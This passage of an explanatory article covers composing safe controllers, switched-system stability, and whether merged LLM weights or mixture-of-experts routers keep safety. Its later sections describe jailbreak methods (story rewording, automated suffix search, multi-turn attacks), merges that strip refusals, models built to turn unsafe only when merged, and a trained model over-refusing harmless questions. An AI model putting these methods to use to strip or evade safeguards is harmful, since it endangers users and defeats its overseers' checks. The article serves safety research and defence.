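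*SafeSpace* replaces the switching with one continuous filter that covers the whole union of safe sets. In a simulation, a satellite with weak actuators had to keep its heat shield within a safe angle. Combining five small safe sets let the satellite follow a path around the border of the permitted region, which it couldn't do with a single set. The filter needs an input that satisfies all the relevant barrier conditions wherever the sets overlap.

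### One barrier for every controller

The drone has to respect both limits all the time. One way to ensure this is to give both controllers the same barrier, covering the floor and the ceiling together. The smaller of $h_1$ and $h_2$ is non-negative exactly when both limits hold, but it has a corner where the two are equal, so its rate of change can jump there. Molnar and Ames (2023), in *Composing Control Barrier Functions for Complex Safety Specifications*, use a smooth approximation called a soft minimum. For $k$ barriers it is

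$$-\varepsilon \ln\!\big(e^{-h_1(x)/\varepsilon} + \dots + e^{-h_k(x)/\varepsilon}\big),$$

where a smaller $\varepsilon$ gives a closer approximation. The soft minimum is never above the true minimum and is at most $\varepsilon \ln k$ below it, so any error makes the safe set smaller.

Ahmad and Leahy subtract a further margin of $\varepsilon \ln k$ and give the result to every controller as its barrier. They prove that if the system starts inside the set this barrier defines, it stays within all the original limits through any sequence of handovers. The controllers can still have different goals, but each keeps the system inside the shared set, so every handover happens at a state where the next controller's guarantee applies.

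With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the margin for the drone is 0.05 × ln 2, or about 0.035. Both controllers then keep the drone between roughly 0.035 and 0.965. The floor controller can still command a climb, but it has to slow the drone near the ceiling. The proof assumes that controllers adjust their commands continuously, but real ones adjust them at intervals. Ahmad and Leahy found the margin large enough for the intervals they used, but they haven't derived how large it must be in general.

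Molnar and Ames also handle limits joined by "or". To avoid a rectangular obstacle, a robot must be to the left of it, to the right, above or below. The largest of the four barriers describes this requirement, and a soft maximum smooths it. The soft maximum is never below the true maximum, so it can count some unsafe states as safe. Subtracting a buffer corrects this. Nesting the two operations expresses combinations of "and" and "or".

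Other tasks require a minimum number of limits to hold, no matter which ones. Ong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Combinatorial Control Barrier Functions*, give the example of drones watching a sensitive area. If at least three of five must stay, one drone may leave once another has taken its place. Sixteen combinations of drones meet this requirement, but their method needs only five conditions, one for each drone. It also keeps the exact safe set, with no smoothing error.

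### How often handovers fail

Ahmad and Leahy compared three strategies in 3,000 random simulations of a simple robot that drives forward and turns. Each simulation had two to five barriers and divided the journey into two to six phases, with a handover between phases. The robot started inside the shared safe set, and every target satisfied all the limits. One strategy enforced a single barrier in each phase, another enforced all the barriers as separate conditions, and the third used the shared barrier.

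The shared barrier kept the robot safe in all 3,000 simulations. Enforcing one barrier at a time usually failed, and with six phases it was safe in fewer than 10% of runs for every number of barriers. Ahmad and Leahy model this by giving each handover the same chance $p_0$ of leading to a breach, independently of the others. A run with $n$ phases has $n-1$ handovers, so it stays safe with probability

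$$(1-p_0)^{\,n-1}.$$

They fitted $p_0$ to the simulations. The fitted values imply the following chances of a safe run:

| Barriers | Fitted $p_0$ | Safe with 2 phases | Safe with 3 phases | Safe with 6 phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.54 | 46% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.70 | 30% | 9% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 0.84 | 16% | 3% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 0.90 | 10% | 1% | 0.001% |

Adding barriers raises $p_0$ because it shrinks the region where all the limits hold, while each controller still enforces only one of them. If a controller leaves the robot at a random point in its own safe set, $p_0$ is roughly the fraction of that set where at least one other limit fails.

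The independence assumption is most plausible when each controller nearly reaches its target before handing over, because little of the earlier motion then carries forward. The model also assumes that the first phase is safe, but the drone's first phase was not. In the simulations, the fitted $p_0$ accounts for any breaches in that phase.

In a separate test, the robot crossed rocky terrain beside a cliff in four phases. When each phase enforced one barrier, only the third phase enforced the distance from the cliff, and none of the 50 runs was safe. The robot kept its heading at each handover, which carried it over the edge near two of them. With either of the other strategies, all 50 runs were safe.

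### When the limits conflict

Enforcing each barrier as a separate condition also became less reliable as the number of barriers grew. With five barriers and six phases, only 58% of runs were safe. Sometimes no input satisfied all the conditions, even though each could be satisfied alone.

Suppose a robot stands between two walls that close in at 1 metre per second each. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be its distances from the left and right walls, and $u$ its speed to the right. With $\alpha(h)=h$, the barrier conditions are

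$$u - 1 \ge -h_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -u - 1 \ge -h_2 .$$

When the robot is 0.75 metres from each wall, the condition for the left wall requires it to move right at 0.25 metres per second or faster. The condition for the right wall requires it to move left at least that fast, so the robot can satisfy either condition but not both.

Adding the two inequalities cancels $u$ and leaves $h_1 + h_2 \ge 2$, so the conditions conflict whenever the gap is under 2 metres. Molnar and Ames prove a general version of this test. If the input has no limit, the conditions can be satisfied together exactly when every non-negative weighted sum of them that cancels the input leaves a true inequality.

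In the simulations, a controller that could find no suitable input fell back on its nominal command, ignoring every barrier. The 58% partly reflects this fallback, and a more careful one might have done better. The shared barrier imposes only one condition, which depends mostly on the nearest limit. A controller can sometimes satisfy that condition even when the separate conditions conflict.

The shared barrier doesn't remove every conflict, though, since no controller can keep the robot safe once the walls meet. The theorem assumes that some permitted input satisfies the shared condition at every state in the shared set, which was not proved for the random cases. The theorem guarantees safety when such inputs exist and the controller adjusts continuously. The perfect score is therefore mainly evidence that these assumptions held closely enough in the cases drawn. Ahmad and Leahy leave open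 how to make the theorem guarantee that a safe input exists.

### Switching between stable systems

Handovers can also fail when both controllers steer towards the same state and there is no obstacle. The two controllers from Fazel and colleagues are each stable alone but unstable when averaged, and alternating between them is worse. From $(1,0,0)$, the gain $K_1$ takes the state to $(0,1,0)$, and $K_2$ then takes it to $(10,0,0)$. Alternating therefore makes the disturbance grow tenfold every two steps, compared with fivefold for the average.

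Lin and Antsaklis (2009), in *Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, present a theorem that a set of linear systems is stable under every switching sequence exactly when it is stable under every blend, including blends whose weights change over time. So if an average of the systems is unstable, some switching sequence is unstable too.

Switching can also stabilise systems that are unstable alone. Suppose one system makes the first coordinate grow as $e^{t}$ and the second shrink as $e^{-3t}$, and another system swaps these rates. Each system alone is unstable, but if they alternate every second, each two-second cycle multiplies both coordinates by $e^{1-3}$, or about 0.14.

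Lecture slides from TU Delft include a standard example of the dangerous kind of switching. The state has two coordinates and follows $\dot x = A_1x$ or $\dot x = A_2x$, where

$$A_1 = \begin{bmatrix} -1 & 10\\ -100 & -1\end{bmatrix}, \qquad
A_2 = \begin{bmatrix} -1 & 100\\ -10 & -1\end{bmatrix}.$$

The state spirals in to zero under either $A_1$ or $A_2$ alone, along tall, narrow ellipses for $A_1$ and wide, flat ones for $A_2$. Starting from $(1,0)$, $A_1$ takes the state to about $(0,-3)$ in 0.05 seconds. If $A_2$ then takes over, the state reaches about $(-9,0)$ in another 0.05 seconds. Continuing to switch every quarter turn multiplies the distance from zero by about nine each half turn.

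One remedy is to find a common Lyapunov function, a measure of the state's size that shrinks under both systems. If one exists, no sequence of switches can make that measure grow. Shorten, Wirth and colleagues report in *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems* that any set of linear systems that is exponentially stable under arbitrary switching has a common Lyapunov function. The Delft pair has no such function because it is not stable under arbitrary switching.

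Finding a common Lyapunov function can be hard. A single stable linear system always has a quadratic one, whose level curves are ellipses in two dimensions. Several systems may have a common Lyapunov function but no quadratic one, and the level curves of the common function can be arbitrarily complex. But if the systems are all stable and their matrices commute, meaning that $A_1A_2 = A_2A_1$, a common quadratic function always exists.

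Testing only switching patterns that repeat is not a reliable way to check that a system is stable. *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025) shows that a system can be stable under all repeating patterns but not under every possible pattern.

The other standard remedy is to require a minimum time between switches, called a dwell time. Lin and Antsaklis explain that if every system is exponentially stable, a long enough dwell time always keeps the combination stable. For the Delft pair we can calculate one. If the state is at distance $r$ from zero when a system takes over, its distance $t$ seconds later is at most

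$$\sqrt{10}\; r\, e^{-t}.$$

The factor $\sqrt{10}$ appears because each ellipse is about 3.2 times as long as it is wide. After $\tfrac12\ln 10 \approx 1.15$ seconds, the bound has fallen back to $r$. If each system runs for longer than that before the next takes over, the distance shrinks from one switch to the next and never exceeds 3.2 times its starting value. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (2024) describes how similar bounds can be derived more generally from the systems' separate Lyapunov functions.

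A system stays stable if its switches are far enough apart on average. But this average dwell time condition doesn't guarantee that the state stays within a fixed limit. In the Delft example, one early switch takes the state to nine times its starting distance from zero. If the safety limit is four times the starting distance, the system has failed, even if the state shrinks to zero afterwards.

Engineers can also make handovers depend on the state instead of the time. They give each system its own Lyapunov function and allow a switch only when the new system's function has a value no larger than the old one's. For the Delft pair, suitable functions are $10x_1^2 + x_2^2$ for $A_1$ and $x_1^2 + 10x_2^2$ for $A_2$. At $(0,-3)$ their values are 9 and 90, so this rule would forbid the switch from $A_1$ to $A_2$ that sends the state out to $(-9,0)$.

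## Does merging the weights of safe models give a safe model?

Model merging produces a new model, whereas after a handover both controllers still exist and engineers can test either one. Merging needs no further training, and the merged model costs no more to run than one of the originals. *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that public hubs host tens of thousands of merged models. Typically, someone takes a chat model that has had safety training and adds a skill, such as mathematics, from another version of the same model.

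Unlike a linear controller, a neural network has layers, and each layer multiplies the previous layer's output by its own weights. A network made by averaging two others' weights can therefore do something that neither original would do.

### Averages and sums

In plain weight averaging, each weight of the merged model is the mean of the corresponding weights in the originals. Task arithmetic works with changes to a shared base model. If $\theta_{\text{base}}$ stands for the base's weights and $\theta_i$ for the weights after fine-tuning (further training) on task $i$, the task vector is $\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_{\text{base}}$. The merged model is

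$$\theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_i \lambda_i \tau_i ,$$

where the weights $\lambda_i$ set how much of each change to add. Writing $s$ for the sum of the $\lambda_i$, this is the same as

$$\theta = (1-s)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i .$$

If the $\lambda_i$ are non-negative and $s$ is at most 1, the merge is a convex combination of the fine-tuned models and the base. If $s$ is more than 1, the base has a negative coefficient, so the merge extrapolates instead of averaging. Suppose one parameter is 2 in the base, 3 in one fine-tune and 4 in another. Averaging the two fine-tunes gives 3.5, but adding both task vectors in full gives 2 + 1 + 2 = 5, higher than in any of the three models.

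*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) scales up a single task vector, the change in weights that turns a pre-trained model into one that follows instructions. As the scaling factor $\lambda$ rose from 1.1 to 2, the score on a test of instruction following fell from 75.4% to 10.3%, and accuracy on hard mathematics problems from 55.1% to 0.6%.

Other methods edit the task vectors before adding them. TIES sets the smallest entries to zero, picks the dominant sign for each weight and averages only the entries with that sign. DARE drops entries at random and scales up the rest to compensate. If it drops 90% of them, it multiplies the others by ten. Another method, SLERP, interpolates between two sets of weights along an arc instead of a straight line.

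### A model with two weights

A small example shows why no general guarantee exists. Suppose a model rates how dangerous a request is by multiplying the true danger by a weight $a$ and then by a weight $b$. The model is safe if its rating is never below the true danger, which means $ab \ge 1$.

The models $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ are both safe and behave identically, because each returns the number it receives. But their average is $(0, 0)$, which rates every request as harmless. By contrast, $(1, 1)$ and $(1.2, 0.9)$ average to $(1.1, 0.95)$, whose product is 1.045, so this merge is safe.

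The safe models form two separate regions, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. Each region is convex, so averaging two safe models from the same region always gives a safe one. Averaging models from different regions can give an unsafe one. If both models start as copies of $(1, 1)$ and training changes them only a little, they stay in the positive region.

Something similar happens in large networks. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain that reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orderings. Two networks trained separately from scratch will almost certainly have their units in different orders, so averaging them mixes unrelated weights. Fine-tunes of one base model inherit its ordering, which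 is the main reason they usually merge well.

They also tend to stay close together. Let $\ell$ be the loss, the number that training tries to reduce, and let $M$ limit how sharply it can curve. Song and Zheng give the bound

$$\ell\Big(\frac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2}\Big) - \frac{\ell(\theta_1)+\ell(\theta_2)}{2} \;\le\; \frac{M}{8}\,\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2 .$$

The left side is how much worse the merged model is than the average of the originals. Halving the distance between the originals cuts the bound to a quarter.

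In the two-weight model, taking $-ab$ as the loss gives $M = 1$. The squared distance between $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ is 8, so merging them can lower the product $ab$ by at most 1, which is exactly how much it falls. For $(1,1)$ and $(1.2, 0.9)$, the squared distance is 0.05. Their products average 1.04, and the merged model's product can be lower than that by at most about 0.006, so the bound alone proves that the merge is safe.

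The bound is much less useful as a safety guarantee for language models, because it covers only what the loss measures. If $\ell$ is the error on mathematics problems, a low value after merging does not show how the model answers a request for help with a crime.

### Using the same margin twice

Even fine-tunes that lie close together can become unsafe when someone adds their task vectors in full. Suppose the base model has a safety margin of 1, and each of two task vectors uses up 0.6 of it. Each fine-tuned model is safe, with 0.4 to spare. If the effects add up in proportion to the weights, averaging uses

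$$0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.6$$

of the margin, so the average is as safe as the originals. Adding both vectors in full uses 1.2 and exceeds the margin by 0.2. The two valves overfilled the tank in the same way. To stay within the margin with equal weights, each $\lambda$ must be at most about 0.83.

People who merge models often keep the total weight on the task vectors fixed for this sort of reason. *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines merging with weights that add up to a constant, often 1. This prevents the overshoot in the example, but each task vector counts for less as the number of models grows.

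### What happens when people merge real models

Hammoud and colleagues found in 2024 that merging models with specialized skills into an aligned model could make it less safe. Later experiments have produced more varied results.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, merged two models from each of three families by task arithmetic. In each pair, one was a chat model with safety training and the other was an instruction-tuned model. They then sent every model 520 harmful requests and counted the harmful responses:

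| Family | Chat model | Instruction-tuned model | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 3.1% | 8.1% | 1.9% |
| Llama 3 | 1.0% | 1.9% | 3.1% |
| Mistral | 25.0% | 21.9% | 24.0% |

All three merges were close to their sources. The Llama 3 merge was slightly worse than both of its sources, with about six more harmful responses than the worse one. With a 2% limit, two models that passed would have produced a merge that failed. These were ordinary models, but Li and colleagues also show that someone can build models that pass safety checks individually but become unsafe when merged.

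Ma and colleagues tested 120 merges in an August 2026 benchmark. Each merge added one of two task vectors to one of three chat models, either a mathematics skill or the change that makes an "uncensored" model stop refusing. They used four merging methods and five values of $\lambda$, from 0.2 to 1. Each merge received 400 harmful requests, and a response counted as harmful only if two separate classifiers labeled it harmful.

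When $\lambda$ is 1, plain task arithmetic with one vector reproduces the fine-tuned model. Smaller values give models on the straight line between the chat model and the fine-tuned one. On all six lines, no merge's rate of harmful responses exceeded that of the worse end by more than 0.3 percentage points, or about one request in 400. This is good evidence for averaging a chat model with its fine-tuned version, but it doesn't cover adding several skills at once.

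The effect of adding the mathematics skill depended on the chat model. Mistral-7B gave harmful responses 48.3% of the time before merging, and its merges with the mathematics model did so 50% to 66.5% of the time. The mathematics model was already at 65.2% before merging, so the harm did not come from averaging. Adding mathematics appeared to make Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B safer, but Ma and colleagues attribute most of that to how the classifiers scored requests for copyrighted text. The choice of merging method hardly mattered for the two stronger chat models, where the four methods agreed to within 3.5 percentage points.

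A single safe model loses much of its safety when it is merged with unsafe ones. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned five versions of the same base model, for mathematics, code, languages, safety and following instructions, and then merged them in every combination. With Llama 3.2 3B, harmful requests succeeded 10.9% of the time against the safety version and 64.4% of the time against the merge of all five, which was slightly worse than the 59.4% average for the five separate models. With Llama 3.1 8B, the rate was 18.4% for the safety version and 57.2% for the merge.

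Dilution explains only part of this. An equal merge of five models gives the safety version a weight of one fifth. But merging four of the Llama 3.1 models, including the safety version, gave a rate of 25.6%, and adding the fifth more than doubled it. With another base, Gemma 2 2B, every merge refused between 81% and 90% of the harmful requests, whether or not it included the safety version.

Most of these models are small, but *Command A* (2025), a technical report from Cohere, describes merging specialised versions of a model with 111 billion parameters. The merged model scored 1.8% lower on average than the best specialist for each test, and very few candidate merges failed badly at any skill. The report still calls merging a coarse operation with no guarantee of a good result, and Cohere trained the merged model further to recover the lost performance. These tests mainly measured skill,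 so they don't show whether merging preserves safety equally well in large models.

### Mixing in a little of the base model

Merged models can lose safety before they lose other abilities. Hu and colleagues merged instruction-tuned models with the pre-trained versions of the same models, which have had no safety training. This made the models less overconfident, as intended, and some merged models were also more accurate than either original.

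They then measured safety at nine points between the two versions. Gemma-3-12B scored 43.2 on a toxicity benchmark before instruction tuning and 86.4 after it, where a higher score is safer. With 90% of the weight on the tuned version, the merge scored only 58.2, losing about two thirds of the improvement. At the same setting, the score for following instructions fell only from 77.1% to 76.2%, so testing that ability alone would not have revealed the loss of safety.

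For Qwen2.5-7B, all nine merges did worse than both original models on the toxicity benchmark. The tuned original scored 82.8 and the pre-trained one 60.3, while the merges scored between 57.8 and 59.3. Hu and colleagues also tested the models for knowledge that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Lower scores are safer on this test, but every Gemma merge scored higher than both originals, as did most of the Qwen merges.

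Hu and colleagues argue that any such merge is at least as safe as the pre-trained model, which is already public. Their measurements contradict this, though the differences are small. The higher knowledge scores, at most about 2.5 points above either original, may just reflect the merges' better general accuracy. But the toxicity scores show that a merge can score outside the range of its two sources even when its weights lie between theirs.

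### Two kinds of safety in one model

The original models can also be safe in different ways. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B. One, trained to sort medical requests into four levels of harm, did so correctly 77% of the time. The other, trained to refuse requests that use tricks to get around safety training, refused 88% of them. Neither model could do the other's task.

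Choudhary and colleagues then merged the two using four methods, weighting them equally each time. The merged models still refused 81% to 85% of the tricky requests, but they put at most 12.9% of the medical requests in the right category, compared with about 25% for guessing. A hospital that relied on those categories to decide which requests needed a doctor's attention would have lost its safeguard.

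The two task vectors were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, so they did not oppose each other. But the refusal vector was four to five times as large in every layer, so equal weights did not give the two changes equal influence. The refusal model had trained on about 262,000 examples and the sorting model on about 9,000.

To test whether the difference in vector size explained the result, Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusal model on 9,000 examples. With three of the four methods, the merged models still sorted at most 10.5% of requests correctly. The fourth, which combines DARE and TIES, reached 20%, but its refusal rate fell to 29.2%. The difference in size therefore seems to explain only part of the result. The researchers propose scaling the vectors to the same size before merging, but have not yet tested this.

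### Attacks that adapt to the model

Most tests of merged models send a fixed list of requests, but a determined attacker keeps trying until something works. Ma and colleagues compared the two approaches on 50 requests, using an automated search for extra text that makes the model comply. They also tried six well-known ways of rewording a request, such as presenting it as part of a story.

On the fixed list, the Qwen and Llama models looked equally safe. Under the automated search, the success rate rose from 10% to 28% against a Qwen mathematics merge and from 6% to 12% against the matching Llama merge. Rewording succeeded even more often, 66% to 76% of the time against the Qwen merges and 22% to 24% against the Llama merges.

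A merged model can inherit its weakness to reworded requests from the original chat model. A mathematics merge of Gemma-2-9B complied with 2% of the requests on the fixed list and 60% after rewording, but the original chat model had already complied with 64% after rewording. The larger Qwen2.5-14B is a possible exception, since merging raised its rate from 54% to 70%, though that is only eight more requests.

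### Merging to restore safety

Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data, such as school mathematics, can weaken its refusals. Several methods use merging to repair the damage. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning reduces the loss of safety while improving performance on the task.

In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) repair only the layers of a fine-tuned model that seem to need it. They first subtract the weights of an unaligned model from those of its aligned version, which shows how safety training changed each layer. They then check how well the change from fine-tuning in each layer lines up with that safety change. If the match falls below a threshold, they average the layer with the same layer from a second model, fine-tuned to answer harmful requests safely.

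They tested the method on four models fine-tuned on school mathematics. The table gives the percentage of problems solved and the percentage of harmful responses on one of their two safety tests:

| Model | Solved, fine-tuned | Solved, repaired | Harmful, original | Harmful, fine-tuned | Harmful, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 27.4 | 27.0 | 5.0 | 27.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.2 | 78.5 | 11.3 | 28.3 | 8.8 |
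| Qwen-2-7B | 70.1 | 72.9 | 18.2 | 25.3 | 8.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 77.0 | 78.4 | 14.2 | 22.1 | 10.1 |

After the repair, three of the four models improved in skill, and the fourth lost 0.4 percentage points. Results were similar for medical questions. Averaging every layer with the original chat model also made all the models safer, but it lowered their skill by between 0.8 and 11.3 points across the two tasks. Djuhera and colleagues found that merging weights that add up to 1 generally worked best. They also tuned the threshold for each model family, so the repair may not work as well at first on a new model.

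A related method adds a safety vector to specialist models. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) reports large safety gains for medical and financial models, with little or no loss on tests of their specialist knowledge.

Ma and colleagues try to prevent the damage before merging. Their method, SubSafe-Merge, compares a chat model with a public copy altered to stop it refusing. The difference between the two gives the directions in weight space that matter for refusal. It then removes any part of a task vector that lies along those directions and adds the rest as usual.

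Adding the uncensored vector to Qwen2.5-7B had raised harmful responses from 19.5% to 46%. SubSafe-Merge lowered the rate to 18.2%, and the model solved as many mathematics problems as before. The method worked equally well for Llama. For Mistral, it brought the rate on the fixed list back to the original level, but the automated search still succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 68% without the repair. A version of SafeMERGE that deletes the change in suspect layers did about as well on Qwen.

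But these tests favoured SubSafe-Merge, because the uncensored vector came from the same kind of alteration that Ma and colleagues had used to find the refusal directions. They also tried a model whose makers had removed its refusals by ordinary fine-tuning. Only 0.1% of its task vector, measured by squared length, lay along those directions, about the same share as for a harmless mathematics skill. Adding that vector to Qwen raised its rate of harmful responses to 47%, and SubSafe-Merge reduced the rate only to 45%.

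## Does a router that picks among experts keep the whole model safe?

A merged model uses the same averaged weights for every input, while a router leaves the components' weights unchanged and selects which components to use for each input. Whether this preserves safety depends on what the router selects from. Some routers select from whole models, such as a cheap one for easy questions and an expensive one for hard ones. The router in a mixture-of-experts model selects from parts of a single network. Other routers select from adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a shared base model.

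### Choosing between whole models

Suppose a company sends each request to one of several chat models. If none of the models ever reveals a password, the routed system never does either, just as with a random choice between two components. The routed system also stays within a limit on the probability of harm if every model does so on every request.

Most safety tests report a model's average failure rate over many requests, but a routed system can exceed a limit on that average even when every model in it stays within the limit. Suppose half of all requests are medical and half are legal. Model A answers 2% of medical requests harmfully and never fails on legal ones, while model B does the reverse, so each fails 1% of the time overall. A router that sends medical requests to A and legal ones to B fails 2% of the time, while one that does the opposite never fails. If $n$ models each have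 an average failure rate of at most $\varepsilon$, the system's average can reach $n\varepsilon$.

A router can also break a safety rule that covers a whole conversation, even when each model keeps it. Suppose a conversation must never give both a patient's name and the diagnosis. One model gives names but never diagnoses, and another gives diagnoses but never names. If the router switches between them, the conversation can include both. tianpan.co's *The Provider Failover That Swapped Your Safety Policy Mid-Conversation* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, describes how a switch can happen by accident when one provider's service fails and the software moves the conversation to another provider's model.

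Keeping each conversation with one model restores the guarantee, just as tossing a single coin at the start did for policies. But the company still needs evidence about whole conversations, which tests of single responses don't provide. In Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 2.19% of the time in one turn and 11.16% over several turns. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 2.74% and 24.68%.

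### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

A language model processes text in layers, each of which updates a list of numbers representing each token. In a mixture-of-experts layer, part of this work falls to a set of small networks, the experts. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, set out the steps. The router first uses the token's numbers $x$ to give each expert $e$ a score $r_e$. It then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

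$$p_e = \frac{e^{r_e}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}} .$$

Only the $k$ experts with the largest weights run. The layer multiplies the output $F_e(x)$ of each by its weight and adds up the results:

$$y = \sum_{e\,\in\,\text{top }k} p_e\,F_e(x) .$$

If four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1, their weights are about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. With $k = 2$, the output is $0.64\,F_1(x) + 0.24\,F_2(x)$. Some models rescale the remaining weights to sum to one, here to about 0.73 and 0.27, which makes the output a convex combination, like the blended command of two controllers. But the theorem about blending requires a known safe set, and nobody knows which of these internal values are safe.

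An expert of this kind takes in numbers partway through a computation and returns other numbers. It can't read a request or write an answer, so "individually safe" has no clear meaning for it. Studying the whole model may not reveal what each expert does. *When Does Sparse Routing Help?* (2026) points out that experts with similar outputs can be hard to tell apart even with an accurate estimate of their combined output.

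### More routes than anyone can test

Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI, has 32 layers and chooses 2 of 8 experts in each. There are 28 ways to choose 2 from 8, so the number of possible routes for one token is

$$28^{32} \approx 2\times10^{46} .$$

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chooses 4 of 32 experts in each of 24 layers, which gives about $2\times10^{109}$ possible routes per token. Testing them all at a trillion per second would take more than $10^{26}$ years.

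Many of these routes may never occur, and nobody can test an ordinary model on every input either. The number of routes matters only if safety depends on which one the model takes. *Sparse Models, Sparse Safety* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, February 2026) showed that some routing configurations turn safe outputs into harmful ones.

Fang (2026), in *路由即对齐* ("Routing Is Alignment"), replaced the router of Qwen3-30B-A3B with random choices but kept the same experts. The share of harmful requests that the model refused fell from 100% to 8.4%. Random routing may also have damaged the model's ability to write sensibly, so the drop doesn't show how many answers were harmful. An automated attack succeeded 20% of the time against the model with its own router, compared with 44% against a dense model (one without separate experts) from the same family.

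### Where refusal sits

Marbut and colleagues looked for the parts responsible for refusal in Mixtral, gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE, a small open model. They located an internal signal that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, suppressed it, and tested each model on 100 harmful requests. When they suppressed the signal found in a whole layer's output, the models answered 66% to 94% of the requests.

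A signal taken from a single expert had 78% of that effect on average when the researchers could search across layers for the expert, but only 54% when the expert had to be in the layer that worked best for the whole-layer method. One expert can therefore carry much of the refusal signal, but some of it lies in other layers or outside the experts.

Placing safety instructions before the user's message seemed to make refusal depend even less on the experts. Within the fixed layer, expert-based methods had 76% of the full effect without such instructions and 46% with them. Marbut and colleagues suggest that the experts hold refusals learned in training, while attention, the part of a model that relates tokens to one another, applies refusals specified in the instructions, but they have not tested this directly.

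Mixtral's experts were less specialised than those of the other two models. In OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b, a few experts ranked first much more often for harmful requests than for harmless ones, or the reverse. In Mixtral, the differences were spread over many more experts. The entropy of these differences, which is higher when they are spread more evenly, was 3.17 for Mixtral, 1.66 for OLMoE and 1.42 for gpt-oss-20b. Marbut and colleagues think having only eight large experts per layer forces each to do more varied work. In the fixed layer, a single Mixtral expert had 49% of the full effect without safety instructions and 1% with the longer of two sets of instructions.

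The router's preference for certain experts on harmful requests was a poor guide to where in the model refusal occurs. Experts selected on this basis had significantly stronger effects than randomly selected ones only in gpt-oss-20b. Even in that model, the router gives nearly equal weight to the four experts it picks, so looking only at the top-ranked expert exaggerates how specialised the experts are.

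### Training that changes the route instead of the experts

If safety depends on the route, safety training might teach the router to avoid bad experts without correcting them. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, called this an alignment shortcut and tested for it. They fine-tuned all of OLMoE's weights to refuse disguised harmful requests, then ran the same requests through the tuned model using the original model's routes. If training had corrected the experts, the model should have stayed safe.

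They compared it with their own method, RASA, which trains the experts and the router in turn. It begins with pairs of prompts that ask for the same harmful thing, one that the model refuses and a disguised version that gets through. For expert $e$ in layer $l$, it computes

$$\Delta_{l,e} = P(\text{active}\mid\text{disguised}) - P(\text{active}\mid\text{refused}),$$

which is how much more often the expert runs when the disguise works. RASA freezes the router and trains only the 10–15% of experts with the largest differences to refuse. It then freezes the experts and trains the router to send disguised requests along routes similar to those of the plain ones. The whole cycle runs three times.

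The table gives the percentage of harmless responses from OLMoE to three kinds of disguised request:

| Disguise | Original model | All weights tuned | All weights tuned, old routes | RASA | RASA, old routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered text | 47 | 99 | 61 | 100 | 94 |
| Nested stories | 10 | 100 | 54 | 100 | 96 |
| Persuasion | 24 | 100 | 55 | 100 | 96 |

Ordinary fine-tuning did correct some experts, since the fine-tuned model was still safer than the original after its old routes were restored. But roughly 40 percentage points of its safety depended on the new routes, compared with 4 to 6 points for RASA. The shortcut also appeared in Mixtral, where restoring the old routes lowered safety by about 40 points.

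Liang and colleagues then swapped experts between models. Returning only the selected experts to their original weights cut the RASA model's share of harmless responses from 100% to 31%, while returning the same number of random experts cut it only to 92%. Putting the repaired experts into the original model raised that model's share from 10% to 74%. Researchers can therefore measure how much a group of experts contributes to a particular model's safety, even though a single expert can't be called safe.

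These results seem to conflict with Marbut and colleagues' finding, because RASA also selects experts by how often they run. But Marbut and colleagues compared harmful requests with harmless ones, which may pick out experts that detect a dangerous topic. RASA compares two versions of the same harmful request, which may pick out experts that affect whether the model refuses.

An attack designed to avoid the repaired experts succeeded 12% of the time against RASA, 60% against ordinary fine-tuning and 85% against the original model. But after RASA training on all three disguises, Qwen3-30B-A3B refused 24% of harmless questions on sensitive subjects, up from 5%. When attackers adapted over several turns, even a version of RASA made for conversations kept OLMoE harmless only 45% to 55% of the time.

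Later fine-tuning can also shift the routes. *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that the routes of harmful requests drifted even when the training data was harmless. Fine-tuning OLMoE on 5,000 ordinary examples mixed with 500 harmful ones raised its rate of unsafe answers from 0% to 62%. The paper's method, SafeMoE, regularly pulls the routing of harmful requests back towards that of the original model, and it held the rate to 5%. But it gives little protection against disguised requests. In Liang and colleagues' tests, OLMoE with SafeMoE gave harmless responses only 18% to 53% of the time.

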